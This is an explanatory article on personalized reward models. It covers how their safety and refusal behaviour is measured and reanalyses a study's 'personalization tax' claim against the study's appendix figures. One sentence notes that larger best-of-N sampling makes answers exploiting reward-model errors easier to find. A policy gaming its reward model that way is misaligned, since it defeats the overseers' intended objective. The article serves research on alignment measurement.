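# Safety declines in personalized alignment experiments with individual reward models

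## Reward models for one person and how their safety is measured

Personalized alignment adapts a language model to the preferences of a single user, whereas ordinary alignment training combines many people's preferences and treats them as if they came from one person. Both commonly rely on a reward model, which scores an answer by predicting how much people, or one person, will like it. A few experiments have trained reward models on individuals' preferences and then checked whether the models still favour safe answers. In the central experiment, reported in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a reward model that already did well on a safety test and trained copies of it on single users' preferences. The safety score fell on two of three datasets, although it fell further when they trained on all users together.

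### From preference pairs to a score

The training data are preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt x with two answers, one of which (y⁺) a user preferred to the other (y⁻). Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model and attaching a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number, the reward r(x, y). The training rule, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step, rests on a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. It converts two rewards into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

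P(y⁺ over y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Training looks for weights that make the observed choices probable. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Say a user asks how to get wine out of a carpet, and the reward model gives a short answer 2.0 and a long one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that the user prefers the short answer. If the user chose the short answer, the loss is 0.20. If the user chose the long one, the loss is 1.70, and training raises the long answer's reward relative to the short one's. The size of the shift depends on the probability the model gave to the rejected answer, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so training changes the model more when the user's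 choice contradicts its prediction.

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. *PerSPL* (2026) concludes that personalized models' rewards are comparable only between answers to the same prompt for the same user. A reward of 3 from one person's model and a reward of 1 from another's does not show that the first person is better served.

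### What changes when the data come from one user

Let D₁, …, Dₙ be the sets of preference pairs from n users. Training with the same loss produces three kinds of reward model, depending on which pairs the model is trained on and whether it receives the user's identity.

- An individual reward model, rᵤ(x, y), minimizes the average loss over Dᵤ alone. Each user gets a separate model.
- A pooled reward model, r(x, y), minimizes the average loss over D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ, without knowing who chose what. Dong and colleagues call it "vanilla"; in their formal description, a majority vote or a similar rule first merges the users' choices.
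- A user-conditioned reward model, r(x, y, u), minimizes the loss over everyone's pairs but takes the user u as an extra input. In the simplest version, which Dong and colleagues call "conditional", the user's ID goes in front of the prompt.

Individual fitting is also used beyond chat assistants. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a Bradley-Terry model for each user in the same way to build a bank of reward models.

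When users disagree, the pooled model averages their preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a case where one user prefers a formal answer and another prefers a casual one. The pooled model gives both answers nearly the same reward, which suits neither user. If a share p of the choices favours one answer, the loss is lowest when that answer's reward exceeds the other's by log(p / (1 − p)). An even split gives a difference of 0. If three out of four users choose the same answer, the difference is 1.10, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 75%, and the model always ranks the two answers wrongly for the fourth user. An individual model doesn't have to average over conflicting users, but it has far fewer pairs to learn from.

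None of these losses includes a safety term. If the training pairs include no dangerous requests, a reward model keeps ranking refusals above harmful answers only to the extent that training on other topics preserves that ranking.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models capture personal taste. In each pair of answers, both are of high general quality, but only one follows the particular user's wishes. Models were mostly tested without the user's history, and the highest accuracy any of them reached in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%. The benchmark does not test safety, and a reward model could easily be accurate on personal preferences but not on safety, or the reverse.

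### From the reward model to the assistant

The language model that writes the answers is called the policy, and a reward model can influence it in two main ways.

The first is training. Developers adjust the policy so that its answers earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for drifting from where it began. In the notation of Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, the policy maximizes

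E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL(policy ‖ initial policy)

where KL is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions and λ sets the price of drifting. The alternative, best-of-N sampling, leaves the policy alone: it writes N answers to the prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest reward. A variant applies the reward at every token, the word fragment a model writes at each step. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, consider this variant the only practical one for large numbers of users, since training a policy for each would cost too much and best-of-N is too slow.

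A reward model's safety score is therefore only an indirect measure of the harm an assistant does. The safety test uses fixed answers that the policy didn't write, and the policy may rarely write anything like the bad ones. If a reward model always ranks compliance with a certain dangerous request above refusal, and the policy complies in one sample out of 1,000, best-of-16 delivers a harmful answer about 1.6% of the time. If the policy complies in 5% of samples, the figure is 56%, even though the reward model and its safety score are the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) makes the general point that a larger N can make results worse, because answers that exploit the reward model's errors become easier to find.

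Studies give mixed results on how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policies it produces. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by corrupting different shares of the training labels. They treated each in turn as the ground truth and compared the accuracy of the others with the quality of the policies they produced. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for training with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. For safety prompts alone, it was 0.69 and 0.53. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark accuracy and best-of-N results across 113 reward models, but they measured those results on tasks such as mathematics and coding, not on safety. In their PPO runs, accuracy mattered little once a reward model was decent, and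 performance suffered more when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. *R-Align* (2026) reports two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy, one of which caused the trained policy's general performance to collapse.

Part of the explanation is that accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks answers correctly, not how far apart their rewards are. Razin and colleagues prove that even if a reward model ranks every pair correctly, a policy trained on it can improve arbitrarily slowly when the answers the policy is likely to give receive nearly equal rewards.

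The link between a reward model's accuracy and the behavior of the policy it guides looks even weaker for personalized reward models. Rezk and colleagues compared these models' ranking accuracy with the guided policy's ability to tell preferred from rejected answers, and found rank correlations (Kendall's τ) of only 0.08 to 0.31. On a dataset with texts that users had written, methods 20 points apart in accuracy produced almost equally good output. Rezk and colleagues did not measure safety, so we can only guess whether a drop in a personalized reward model's safety score carries over to what users read.

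Benchmark scores can also understate how much a reward model has changed. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, a 2026 study of misalignment in reward models, fine-tuning on narrow harmful data produced reward models that ranked harmful advice higher in 86% to 97% of held-out pairs, yet their overall benchmark scores fell by less than 5.5 points.

### Ranking, refusal and toxicity

In these experiments, "safety" refers to three outcomes. One is a property of the reward model, and the other two describe text that a policy has generated.

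Dong and colleagues test how well a reward model ranks answers by harmlessness using RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Each prompt comes with one correct and one incorrect answer, and the reward model scores both. The safety score is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher reward, so guessing gives 50%. The safety part has 740 pairs. In about a third of them, the correct answer responds to a harmless question and the incorrect one refuses, so a lower score can also mean more needless refusals.

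Refusal rate is the share of prompts that a policy declines to answer. Studies should report it separately for harmful prompts, where refusing is usually right, and harmless ones, where it is a fault. They also need a rule for what counts as a refusal. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, gave each policy 440 unsafe prompts and used a second language model, fine-tuned on 2,640 hand-labelled answers, to separate refusals from fulfilled requests. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) uses a simpler method, searching the first 400 characters for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and discarding incoherent text.

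Toxicity concerns how answers are worded. Fraser and colleagues excluded refusals and sent the remaining answers to hate-speech prompts to Perspective API, a Google moderation tool that returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that a reader would find a text toxic. (According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on 31 December 2026, so later studies will need another scorer.) Polite instructions for a burglary would score low, so many studies use a broader classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, and report the share of answers it flags as unsafe.

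A policy's refusal rate can fall even as its answers become less toxic. Suppose that, before fine-tuning, a policy refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and answers 10, and 8 of those answers are toxic. After fine-tuning, it refuses 70 and answers 30, and 5 of those answers are toxic. The policy looks less safe by its refusal rate, which has fallen by 20 points, but it gives fewer toxic answers. The average toxicity of its answers has probably fallen even more, because it now gives 20 more answers and most of them are mild.

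In practice, safety measures can disagree about the effect of fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on ordinary instructions and applied both a refusal classifier and Llama Guard to the models' answers (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). For the smallest model, the share of unsafe answers fell between the first and fifth passes through the data, while compliance with harmful prompts rose overall. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model fulfilled more unsafe requests after fine-tuning, but the average toxicity of its hate-speech answers changed little.

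Some of the disagreement between refusal rates and harm ratings is measurement error. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports that refusals dropped sharply with no consistent rise in a harm score, and attributes this to the score, which only counted keywords. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that policies trained to answer in single letters also answered safety questions in single letters, and Llama Guard flagged many of these answers as unsafe. The two kinds of measure usually agree. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, the refusal label and the Llama Guard label conflicted on 9,653 of 91,090 answers, or 10.6%, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) finds close agreement whenever training changes behaviour by a noticeable amount. None of these studies fitted a model to an individual user, so they are evidence only about how safety is measured.

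### Points, percent and the pooled control

A safety score that goes from 0.92 to 0.82 has fallen by 10 percentage points, or about 11% of its starting value (0.10 / 0.92). The share of pairs that the model gets wrong has more than doubled, from 8% to 18%. Dong and colleagues write "up to 20%" in their abstract without specifying whether they mean percentage points or a relative change. With 740 pairs, a score near 0.92 has a sampling error of about one percentage point, so differences of that size deserve little weight.

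The starting model, meaning the already trained model from which fine-tuning begins, is the obvious baseline. Comparing an individual reward model with it gives the total change. But that change includes whatever any further training on this sort of data would have done, and Fraser and colleagues show that fine-tuning on harmless material can by itself weaken a policy's refusals. To isolate personalization, an experiment also needs a pooled reward model trained from the same starting model:

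individual − starting = (pooled − starting) + (individual − pooled)

The last term is the effect of fitting to one person. Suppose the starting model scores 0.90 and the individual model 0.84. If the pooled model scores 0.88, individual fitting accounts for 4 of the 6 points lost. If the pooled model scores 0.80, individual fitting raises the score by 4 points relative to pooled training, and it would be a mistake to attribute the decline to personalization.

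The pooled control also matters for preference accuracy, because a personalized model's score might look good on its own but still be lower than the pooled model's. On PRISM, a collection of preferences from a diverse group of people, Rezk and colleagues' personalized reward models reached between 52.8% and 74.3%, while the pooled model reached 77.9%.

A reward model trained on all users' pooled data is still an imperfect control. The pooled dataset is normally larger than any one user's, so the pooled model may have had more training. The pooled data also contains contradictory choices that one user's data would not. A better design would add a third model, trained on a random mixture of users' pairs, with the same number of pairs and training steps as the single-user model. This would separate the effect of using one person's data from the effect of using less data.

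## Where the individual preferences came from

Dong and colleagues fitted reward models to 19 users. Only five were people, who were paid to compare summaries of Reddit posts. The other 14 were simulated, meaning that a program supplied the preferences. Six of these were instructions that GPT-4 followed when it chose between answers, and eight were existing reward models.

The source of the choices matters for safety because users can directly teach a reward model only about the kinds of answers they have compared. For example, someone who chooses between a short and a long explanation of inflation expresses no view on whether an assistant should help with a burglary.

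### Six instructions to GPT-4

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) created the P-SOUPS dataset in *Personalized Soups* to train policies for people with conflicting preferences. They wrote two opposing instructions for each of three qualities of an answer.

| Quality | One user wants | The opposing user wants |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | an answer that a young schoolchild can follow | an answer that only a PhD student in the field can follow |
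| Informativeness | a concise answer | a thorough answer with all the background |
| Style | a friendly, funny answer | an unfriendly answer |

To make preference pairs, Jang and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from GPT4-Alpaca, a public collection of instructions for language models. The model Tulu-30B wrote two candidate answers to a prompt while following one of the six instructions, and GPT-4 chose the answer that better fit that instruction. For their own reward models, Jang and colleagues also added a neutral answer and a negative one, because training only on pairs of good candidates had proved less robust. They ranked these extra answers in a fixed order instead of using GPT-4, with both candidates above the neutral answer and the neutral answer above the negative one.

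Dong and colleagues describe eight combinations of preferences in P-SOUPS but list only six users. The eight come from Jang and colleagues' evaluation of their policies, in which they imagined people with one preference from each row of the table, such as simple, concise and friendly (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). But GPT-4 labelled the training pairs with one preference at a time. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, treat each of these preferences as a user. After removing duplicates, they count between 8,239 and 9,356 comparisons per user and 53,471 in all. Dong and colleagues give 53,000, so their six users are almost certainly the six individual preferences. *BAPO* (2024) also counts six preferences in the dataset.

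A P-SOUPS user has only one preference, which is narrower than any real person's preferences. For example, the user who wants concise answers doesn't care whether they are friendly, accurate or legal.

### Reward models in place of people

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, wanted a larger and more varied population. They assembled 10,402 prompts, had eight language models answer each one, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and scored every answer with existing reward models. Each of these reward models can serve as a user who prefers whichever answer it scores higher. An individual reward model fitted to such a user therefore learns to imitate an existing reward model.

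Dong and colleagues say that the dataset uses eight reward models, and they report results for eight users without naming them. Zollo and colleagues name ten, and so do not settle which eight Dong and colleagues used. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) and *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) also describe PersonalLLM as having ten. The ten are:

- three from OpenAssistant: oasst-rm-2-pythia-6.9b, oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b and reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2
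- three from a developer called weqweasdas: RM-Gemma-2B, RM-Gemma-7B and RM-Mistral-7B
- FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1
- Mistral-RM-for-RAFT-GSHF-v0
- reward-model-Mistral-7B-instruct-Unified-Feedback
- beaver-7b-v1.0-cost

The last of these is an odd choice for a user. It is a cost model from a Peking University safety project, trained to give higher numbers to more harmful answers. If Zollo and colleagues used its raw output as a reward, this user would tend to prefer the more harmful of two answers. They don't mention reversing the sign. Dong and colleagues don't say whether the model was among their eight, but if it was, and its sign was unchanged, one of their PersonalLLM users had a preference that bears directly on safety.

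The other models do not represent individual tastes in any ordinary sense either, because most are probably pooled reward models that average over many people's preferences. Some also share a developer, which may make them agree more often than unrelated users would. Zollo and colleagues present their simulated users as a difficult test for personalization methods and do not claim that these users closely resemble human behaviour.

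New users come from mixing the reward models. User u scores an answer with a weighted sum:

Rᵤ(x, y) = w₁ · RM₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀ · RM₁₀(x, y)

The weights are positive, add up to 1, and are drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution with one parameter, α. When α is very small, nearly all the weight falls on one reward model, so the user's preferences almost exactly match that model's scores. A large α makes the weights nearly equal, so all users have similar preferences.

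The formula doesn't put the reward models' scores on a common scale, so a model with widely spread scores can influence the total more than one with a larger weight. Suppose a user gives model A a weight of 0.7 and model B a weight of 0.3. Model A scores two answers 2.0 and 1.0, and model B scores them 0 and 4.0. The user's totals are 1.4 and 1.9, so the user prefers the second answer even though model A has the larger weight and scores the first answer higher.

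Mixing produces varied preferences. Zollo and colleagues drew 1,000 users and asked which of the eight answers each liked best. The most popular answer won a majority for only about half of the prompts, compared with close to 90% when they instead had a single reward model judge as different people based on descriptions of them. The users created by mixing tended to like educational answers and dislike very formal ones, to varying degrees, but shared no preference for length or bullet points.

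### Five people who compared summaries

The human choices come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI project. Annotators read a Reddit post and two short summaries of it, then chose the better summary. The dataset is called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), after the label Reddit users put before their own summaries. The released data include an ID for each annotator, and Dong and colleagues kept the choices of the five annotators who had made the most.

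OpenAI hired these annotators to apply a common standard rather than their personal taste. They completed paid training on shared examples, and the researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. During the project, the researchers discussed disagreements with annotators and dismissed the weakest performers. The instructions listed the qualities of a good summary roughly in order of importance, starting with whether it captures the essence of the post, followed by clarity, accuracy, purpose, brevity and style. This process suited training one summarizer, but it removed much of the individual variation that a study of personalization needs.

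Some results "on TL;DR" use simulated preferences instead of human ones. Li and colleagues kept the annotators' IDs but replaced their choices, making a random 70% of annotators always prefer the longer summary and the other 30% always prefer the shorter one.

### How much the users disagree

Dong and colleagues compare the datasets with three measures of disagreement.

| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
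|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 instructions to GPT-4 | 8 reward models | 5 people |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs with strong disagreement | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Users' agreement with the majority | 0.51 to 0.59 | 0.33 to 0.93 | 0.81 to 0.87 |

A pair counts towards "any disagreement" if at least one user chooses differently from the rest. "Strong disagreement" means that at least 30% of users depart from the majority, which requires two of the six users in P-SOUPS, three of the eight in PersonalLLM and two of the five in TL;DR. On 71% of PersonalLLM pairs, there is disagreement but not strong disagreement, meaning that only one or two of the eight users dissent.

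Dong and colleagues measure agreement with the majority by taking a majority vote on each pair and counting how often each user's choice matches it. They call anyone who matches it less than half the time a minority user. One PersonalLLM user qualifies, with an agreement of 0.33. That user disagrees with the majority on 67% of pairs, which may account for much of the dataset's 87%.

No P-SOUPS user falls below 0.5, even though each has a direct opponent. Opposing instructions tend to split the vote three to three, which leaves no majority to disagree with. Every user therefore ends up near 0.5, and the definition of a minority user stops being useful. Pooling such users also leaves a reward model with almost nothing to learn. Dong and colleagues' pooled model predicted P-SOUPS choices correctly 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

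It is less clear which pairs the figures describe. Disagreement can be counted only where several users judged the same two answers. Jang and colleagues describe writing candidate answers separately for each instruction. Stiennon and colleagues gave most comparisons to one annotator, and only 10–20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool. Dong and colleagues do not explain how they matched users' choices. The shared pairs may be a small part of the data, at least for TL;DR.

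The TL;DR disagreement might also be mostly annotator error. If five annotators had identical taste but each independently picked the wrong summary 17% of the time, any two of them would agree on 0.83² + 0.17², or 72%, of pairs, which is the rate that Stiennon and colleagues report. Each would side with the majority about 84% of the time, in the middle of the range that Dong and colleagues found. At least one annotator would dissent on 61% of pairs and at least two on 20%. The actual figures are 49% and 27%, and errors that cluster on difficult pairs would move the predictions toward those figures. The five people may still have had tastes of their own, but the published measures can be explained largely without them.

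### Consistent programs and inconsistent people

A PersonalLLM user always makes the same choice when given the same pair of answers, because a reward model is a fixed calculation. But many reward models give slightly different scores depending on how many texts they process at once, so Zollo and colleagues scored answers one at a time and checked that the results were reproducible. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* also uses reward models as users, and user k prefers y to y′ whenever rₖ(x, y) > rₖ(x, y′).

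Single scores also rule out circular preferences. If a reward model scores answer A above B and B above C, it must score A above C, whereas a person with the same first two preferences might choose C over A.

Dong and colleagues also assign perfect consistency to P-SOUPS, but for that dataset it is more of an assumption. GPT-4 can choose differently when asked the same question again or shown the answers in a different order. Jang and colleagues do not describe asking it the same question twice, so the dataset cannot show how stable GPT-4's choices were.

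Dong and colleagues list the human annotators' consistency as a question mark because the choices they used include no repeated judgments by the same person. They argue that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9, and that it falls when people have weak opinions or the two answers are very similar. The 0.9 is only a rough guide, because it comes from the range that survey researchers consider desirable for Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items in a questionnaire go together, not how often a person repeats a choice.

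A user's consistency limits how much personalization can achieve. Dong and colleagues define the "room for personalization" as the gap between how well a pooled model predicts a user's choices and how consistent that user is. Even if a pooled model predicted the majority vote perfectly, the gap in P-SOUPS would be 41 to 49 percentage points. In TL;DR, with human consistency at 0.9, it would be only 3 to 9 points. Safety losses on P-SOUPS therefore occur with far more room for personalization than ordinary annotators are likely to provide.

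Perfectly consistent preferences may also push a model further from where it started. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the ideal reward difference is about 2.2 for a user who picks the same kind of answer 90% of the time. For a user who picks it every time, the ideal difference is infinite, so further training can always reduce the loss by widening the difference.

Li and colleagues saw this when they trained a policy directly on their altered TL;DR choices. They had changed three annotators' choices to always favor the shorter summary, and for those annotators the policy produced empty summaries, although the training data contained none. Li and colleagues had predicted this and counted it as a success, because an empty summary is the best possible answer for someone who always wants fewer words. A real person who likes brevity would presumably not want an empty summary, so experiments with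 simulated users may overstate how much a model changes when it adapts to a human.

### Harmful requests and refusals in the training pairs

TL;DR offers the least opportunity to learn about refusals. The model's task is to summarize a post, so a refusal would just be a failed summary. More than half of the posts come from a forum about relationships. Stiennon and colleagues used simple rules to remove posts on topics such as graphic sex and suicide, though they warn that the remaining posts often contain offensive material. None of the criteria they list for comparing summaries concerns harm. The five annotators' preferences could teach a reward model what a good summary looks like, but not when an assistant should refuse.

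There is less evidence for P-SOUPS. Jang and colleagues do not say whether the 10,000 prompts include harmful requests, or whether Tulu-30B refused any of them. None of their six instructions mentions danger or refusal, and the closest to harmful is a request for an unfriendly answer. If the pairs included a few refusals, GPT-4 had instructions to judge them by some other quality, such as conciseness.

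Some of PersonalLLM's prompts also appear in the safety test. About 78% of its prompts (8,117) come from Anthropic's data on helpfulness, and another 1,290 come from HelpSteer, a collection of rated answers from Nvidia. The remaining 995 come from RewardBench itself. Most of those are from its general chat sections, but 65 are harmless questions from its safety section, about a quarter of the harmless questions there. None come from its sets of harmful requests.

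An individual reward model fitted to a PersonalLLM user may therefore have trained on some of the questions in its safety test, although with different answers. Any refusals among the training answers would have been mistakes, so learning from a user who disliked them should raise the safety score on such questions.

The answers may include other refusals. Zollo and colleagues chose strong language models partly so that the answers would differ little in toxicity or misinformation, but they did not filter the answers or have anyone inspect the prompts for safety. If any of the 10,402 prompts was a harmful request, one model could have refused it while another helped. The simulated user's choice between those answers would then reflect what the underlying reward model had learned about harm in training.

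If the safety score falls after training on TL;DR, or on P-SOUPS pairs that contain no refusals, the decline must be a side effect of learning something else. In PersonalLLM, some users may have preferred harmful answers to refusals. The dataset's 83,216 answers are public, so researchers could count the refusals and check which ones each reward model ranked lower.

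## One reward model per user: the measured losses

Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that scored 0.92 on safety. The copies they trained on single users' preferences scored 0.82 for P-SOUPS users, 0.88 for PersonalLLM users and 0.93 for TL;DR users. Pooled reward models scored lower than individual ones on all three datasets, and only pooled and user-conditioned models lost more than 20 points.

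### Fine-tuning the starting model

The experiment needed a starting model that already did well on safety, because a model that ranks safe and unsafe answers at random has no safety performance to lose. In their main comparison of methods, Dong and colleagues built reward models on the base version of Llama 2 7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. For the safety experiment, they instead further trained an existing reward model that was "initially optimized for safety and reasoning". They credit it to another group's 2023 paper on a training method called RAFT but don't name the model, so its size and family are unclear.

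The starting model predicted 62% of users' choices on PersonalLLM, 65% on TL;DR and 51% on P-SOUPS, so it still had room to learn about the users. It was evidently not one of the eight reward models that simulate the users in PersonalLLM, since its choices matched those of each one on at most 72% of pairs.

The fine-tuning used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA adds two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, and the model then computes with

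W + (α / r) · B · A

where B has d rows and A has k columns. Training changes only A and B. B normally starts at zero, so before training each copy gives exactly the same rewards as the starting model. The number r, called the rank, limits how complex the correction can be. Dong and colleagues set r to 16 and α to 32, so the product of B and A counts double. A typical matrix in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, the two thin matrices have 131,072 weights between them, less than 1% as many.

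Keeping a separate model for every user takes little extra storage, because all the models share the same large matrices. The model's behaviour can still change a lot. The correction applies to every prompt, including dangerous requests for which the user never compared answers.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 3e-4 (0.0003). That is ordinary for LoRA but much larger than developers usually choose when they train all of a model's weights. Dong and colleagues report no trials of other learning rates or ranks. To keep the number of training steps the same across dataset sizes, they made one pass over 100,000 pairs, up to 10 passes over 10,000, and up to 100 passes over 1,000. They describe no measures to protect safety, such as mixing some safety examples into each user's pairs.

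RewardBench's prompts aren't tied to particular users, which makes it a slightly awkward test for personalized models. Dong and colleagues give one figure per dataset for the individual models, presumably an average over that dataset's users. For the user-conditioned models, they don't say whether they put a user ID in front of the test prompts or, if they did, whose it was.

### Safety and reasoning scores after training

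The scores below come from the preprint's appendix. The starting model scored 0.92 on safety and 0.84 on reasoning, the part of RewardBench that tests whether a reward model ranks correct mathematics and code above incorrect versions. Changes are in percentage points, with the relative change in brackets.

| Dataset | Reward model | Safety | Change | Reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
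| P-SOUPS | Pooled | 0.70 | −22 (−24%) | 0.58 | −26 (−31%) |
| P-SOUPS | User-conditioned | 0.70 | −22 (−24%) | 0.54 | −30 (−36%) |
| P-SOUPS | Individual | 0.82 | −10 (−11%) | 0.77 | −7 (−8%) |
| PersonalLLM | Pooled | 0.83 | −9 (−10%) | 0.75 | −9 (−11%) |
| PersonalLLM | User-conditioned | 0.83 | −9 (−10%) | 0.75 | −9 (−11%) |
| PersonalLLM | Individual | 0.88 | −4 (−4%) | 0.83 | −1 (−1%) |
| TL;DR | Pooled | 0.87 | −5 (−5%) | 0.83 | −1 (−1%) |
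| TL;DR | User-conditioned | 0.93 | +1 (+1%) | 0.83 | −1 (−1%) |
| TL;DR | Individual | 0.93 | +1 (+1%) | 0.84 | 0 (0%) |

The 10-point loss in the individual models for P-SOUPS means their average error rate was more than double the starting model's. If all 740 safety pairs count equally, the starting model ranked about 59 wrongly, the individual models about 133 on average, and the pooled model about 222. The starting model scored 42 points above chance. The pooled model lost just over half of that lead, and the individual models lost about a quarter.

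For the individual models, the total change splits into the change from pooled training and the difference between individual and pooled models:

- P-SOUPS: −10 = −22 + 12
- PersonalLLM: −4 = −9 + 5
- TL;DR: +1 = −5 + 6

Further training on everyone's preferences lowered the safety score by 5 to 22 points. Training on one person's preferences instead lowered it by less or not at all, so on this accounting, individual fitting did not cause the decline. RewardBench also tests ordinary conversation (Chat) and trickier pairs (Chat Hard). Individual models scored higher than the pooled model on all four parts of the benchmark for all three datasets.

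The user-conditioned models did no better than the pooled ones on the two simulated datasets. On PersonalLLM, their scores were identical to two decimal places on all four parts of RewardBench, and on P-SOUPS, their safety scores were the same. The user-conditioned model probably made little use of the user ID, since it predicted 50% of users' choices on P-SOUPS, against 49% for the pooled model.

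The individual models lost somewhat more on safety than on reasoning (10 points versus 7 on P-SOUPS, and 4 versus 1 on PersonalLLM). But their largest loss was on Chat, where their P-SOUPS score fell from 0.96 to 0.76, twice the fall in safety. So the lower safety score was part of a wider decline in how well they judged answers, including in harmless conversation.

### The personalization tax

Dong and colleagues call such losses a "personalization tax", meaning general ability or safety lost when a model is fitted to individual preferences. The name suggests that the model gives up some safety to predict its user better. To check whether this happened, the table uses their figures to compare the change in preference accuracy (how often the model picks the answer the user chose) with the change in safety score, both in points from the starting model.

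| Reward model | P-SOUPS: accuracy / safety | PersonalLLM: accuracy / safety | TL;DR: accuracy / safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | +15 / −10 | +15 / −4 | 0 / +1 |
| Pooled | −2 / −22 | +11 / −9 | −2 / −5 |
| User-conditioned | −1 / −22 | +10 / −9 | +1 / +1 |

Only the individual models on the two simulated datasets fit the idea of a "tax" well, losing safety as they personalized. They gained 15 points of accuracy on both datasets and lost 10 points of safety on one and 4 on the other. The pooled model for P-SOUPS lost 22 points of safety and became slightly worse at predicting the users. The largest safety loss therefore occurred in models that had not personalized at all, probably because the P-SOUPS users contradict each other.

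The individual models lost no safety on TL;DR, the only dataset with human users, but they also gained no accuracy. The starting model, which had not been fitted to these five annotators, predicted 65% of their choices, and the individual models still predicted 65% after training on them. Because the individual models learned nothing measurable about their users, this result can't show whether learning about a real person reduces safety.

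Dong and colleagues attribute the differences in losses between datasets to how much room each leaves for personalization. The individual models lost the most on P-SOUPS, which has the most room, and nothing on TL;DR, which has little. But the pooled models follow the same order, with losses of 22, 9 and 5 points, even though they give every user the same scores and so can't personalize. The order may instead come from the subjects of the prompts, how much the paired answers differ, whether the users are simulated, or some other feature of the datasets. Three datasets that differ in all these ways at once are too few to identify the cause.

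### Where "up to 20%" comes from

Dong and colleagues write in the abstract of their preprint that "personalization can introduce up to 20% safety misalignment", and in the introduction they mention a decline of up to 20% "on safety and reasoning benchmarks". They kept the 20% figure in the abstract of the published version, which appeared in November 2025 in the *Findings* of EMNLP, a conference on language technology.

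No safety score in the appendix fell by exactly 20 points or 20%. The closest drops were 22 points (24%), for the pooled and user-conditioned models on P-SOUPS. The largest average safety drop for individual models was 10 points (11%), about half the headline figure. The only 20-point drop for individual models was in the Chat score on P-SOUPS, which doesn't measure safety.

In the main text, however, Dong and colleagues link the decline to individual models. They write that they fine-tuned the starting model "using individual reward modeling", and that on PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS preference prediction improved while reasoning and safety degraded substantially. None of the three kinds of model in the appendix fits this description in full. The individual models did improve at prediction on both datasets, but their reasoning score on PersonalLLM fell by only one point. The pooled and user-conditioned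 models had larger losses on both datasets, but they predicted no better than chance on P-SOUPS. The chart cited in this passage has the plural "personalization methods" in its caption, so it may well combine several kinds of model.

An overview table near the start of the preprint adds to the confusion by marking individual reward models, but not the pooled model, with a cross in the personalization tax column. The cross apparently means that a method fails to avoid the tax. Judging by the appendix, the pooled model deserves a cross more than the individual models do. Three more elaborate methods also have crosses, but the appendix gives no safety scores for them.

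One way to defend the 20% figure is to count the user-conditioned model as personalization, which it is by design, and to treat 22 as roughly 20. Dong and colleagues do use "personalization" loosely. Their abstract mentions eight personalization methods, but their table of preference accuracy has eight rows only because it includes the pooled model and the starting model. On this reading the claim is roughly true, but it describes a model that had failed to learn anyone's preferences.

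The other defence relies on the words "up to", since six individual models that lost 10 points on average could include one that lost 20. This is possible because Dong and colleagues publish no safety scores for single users. Neither defence supports the conclusion most readers would draw from the abstract, that fitting a reward model to one person typically puts about a fifth of its safety at risk and that ordinary pooled training is safer.

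An online summary of the study by Dong and colleagues says the tax occurs when models "over-fit to specific user preferences", and puts the loss at up to 20% "compared to non-personalized base models". The comparison is with the starting model, but a reader could easily take it to mean that non-personalized training avoids the loss. In the experiment, the non-personalized pooled model lost more than the personalized models did.

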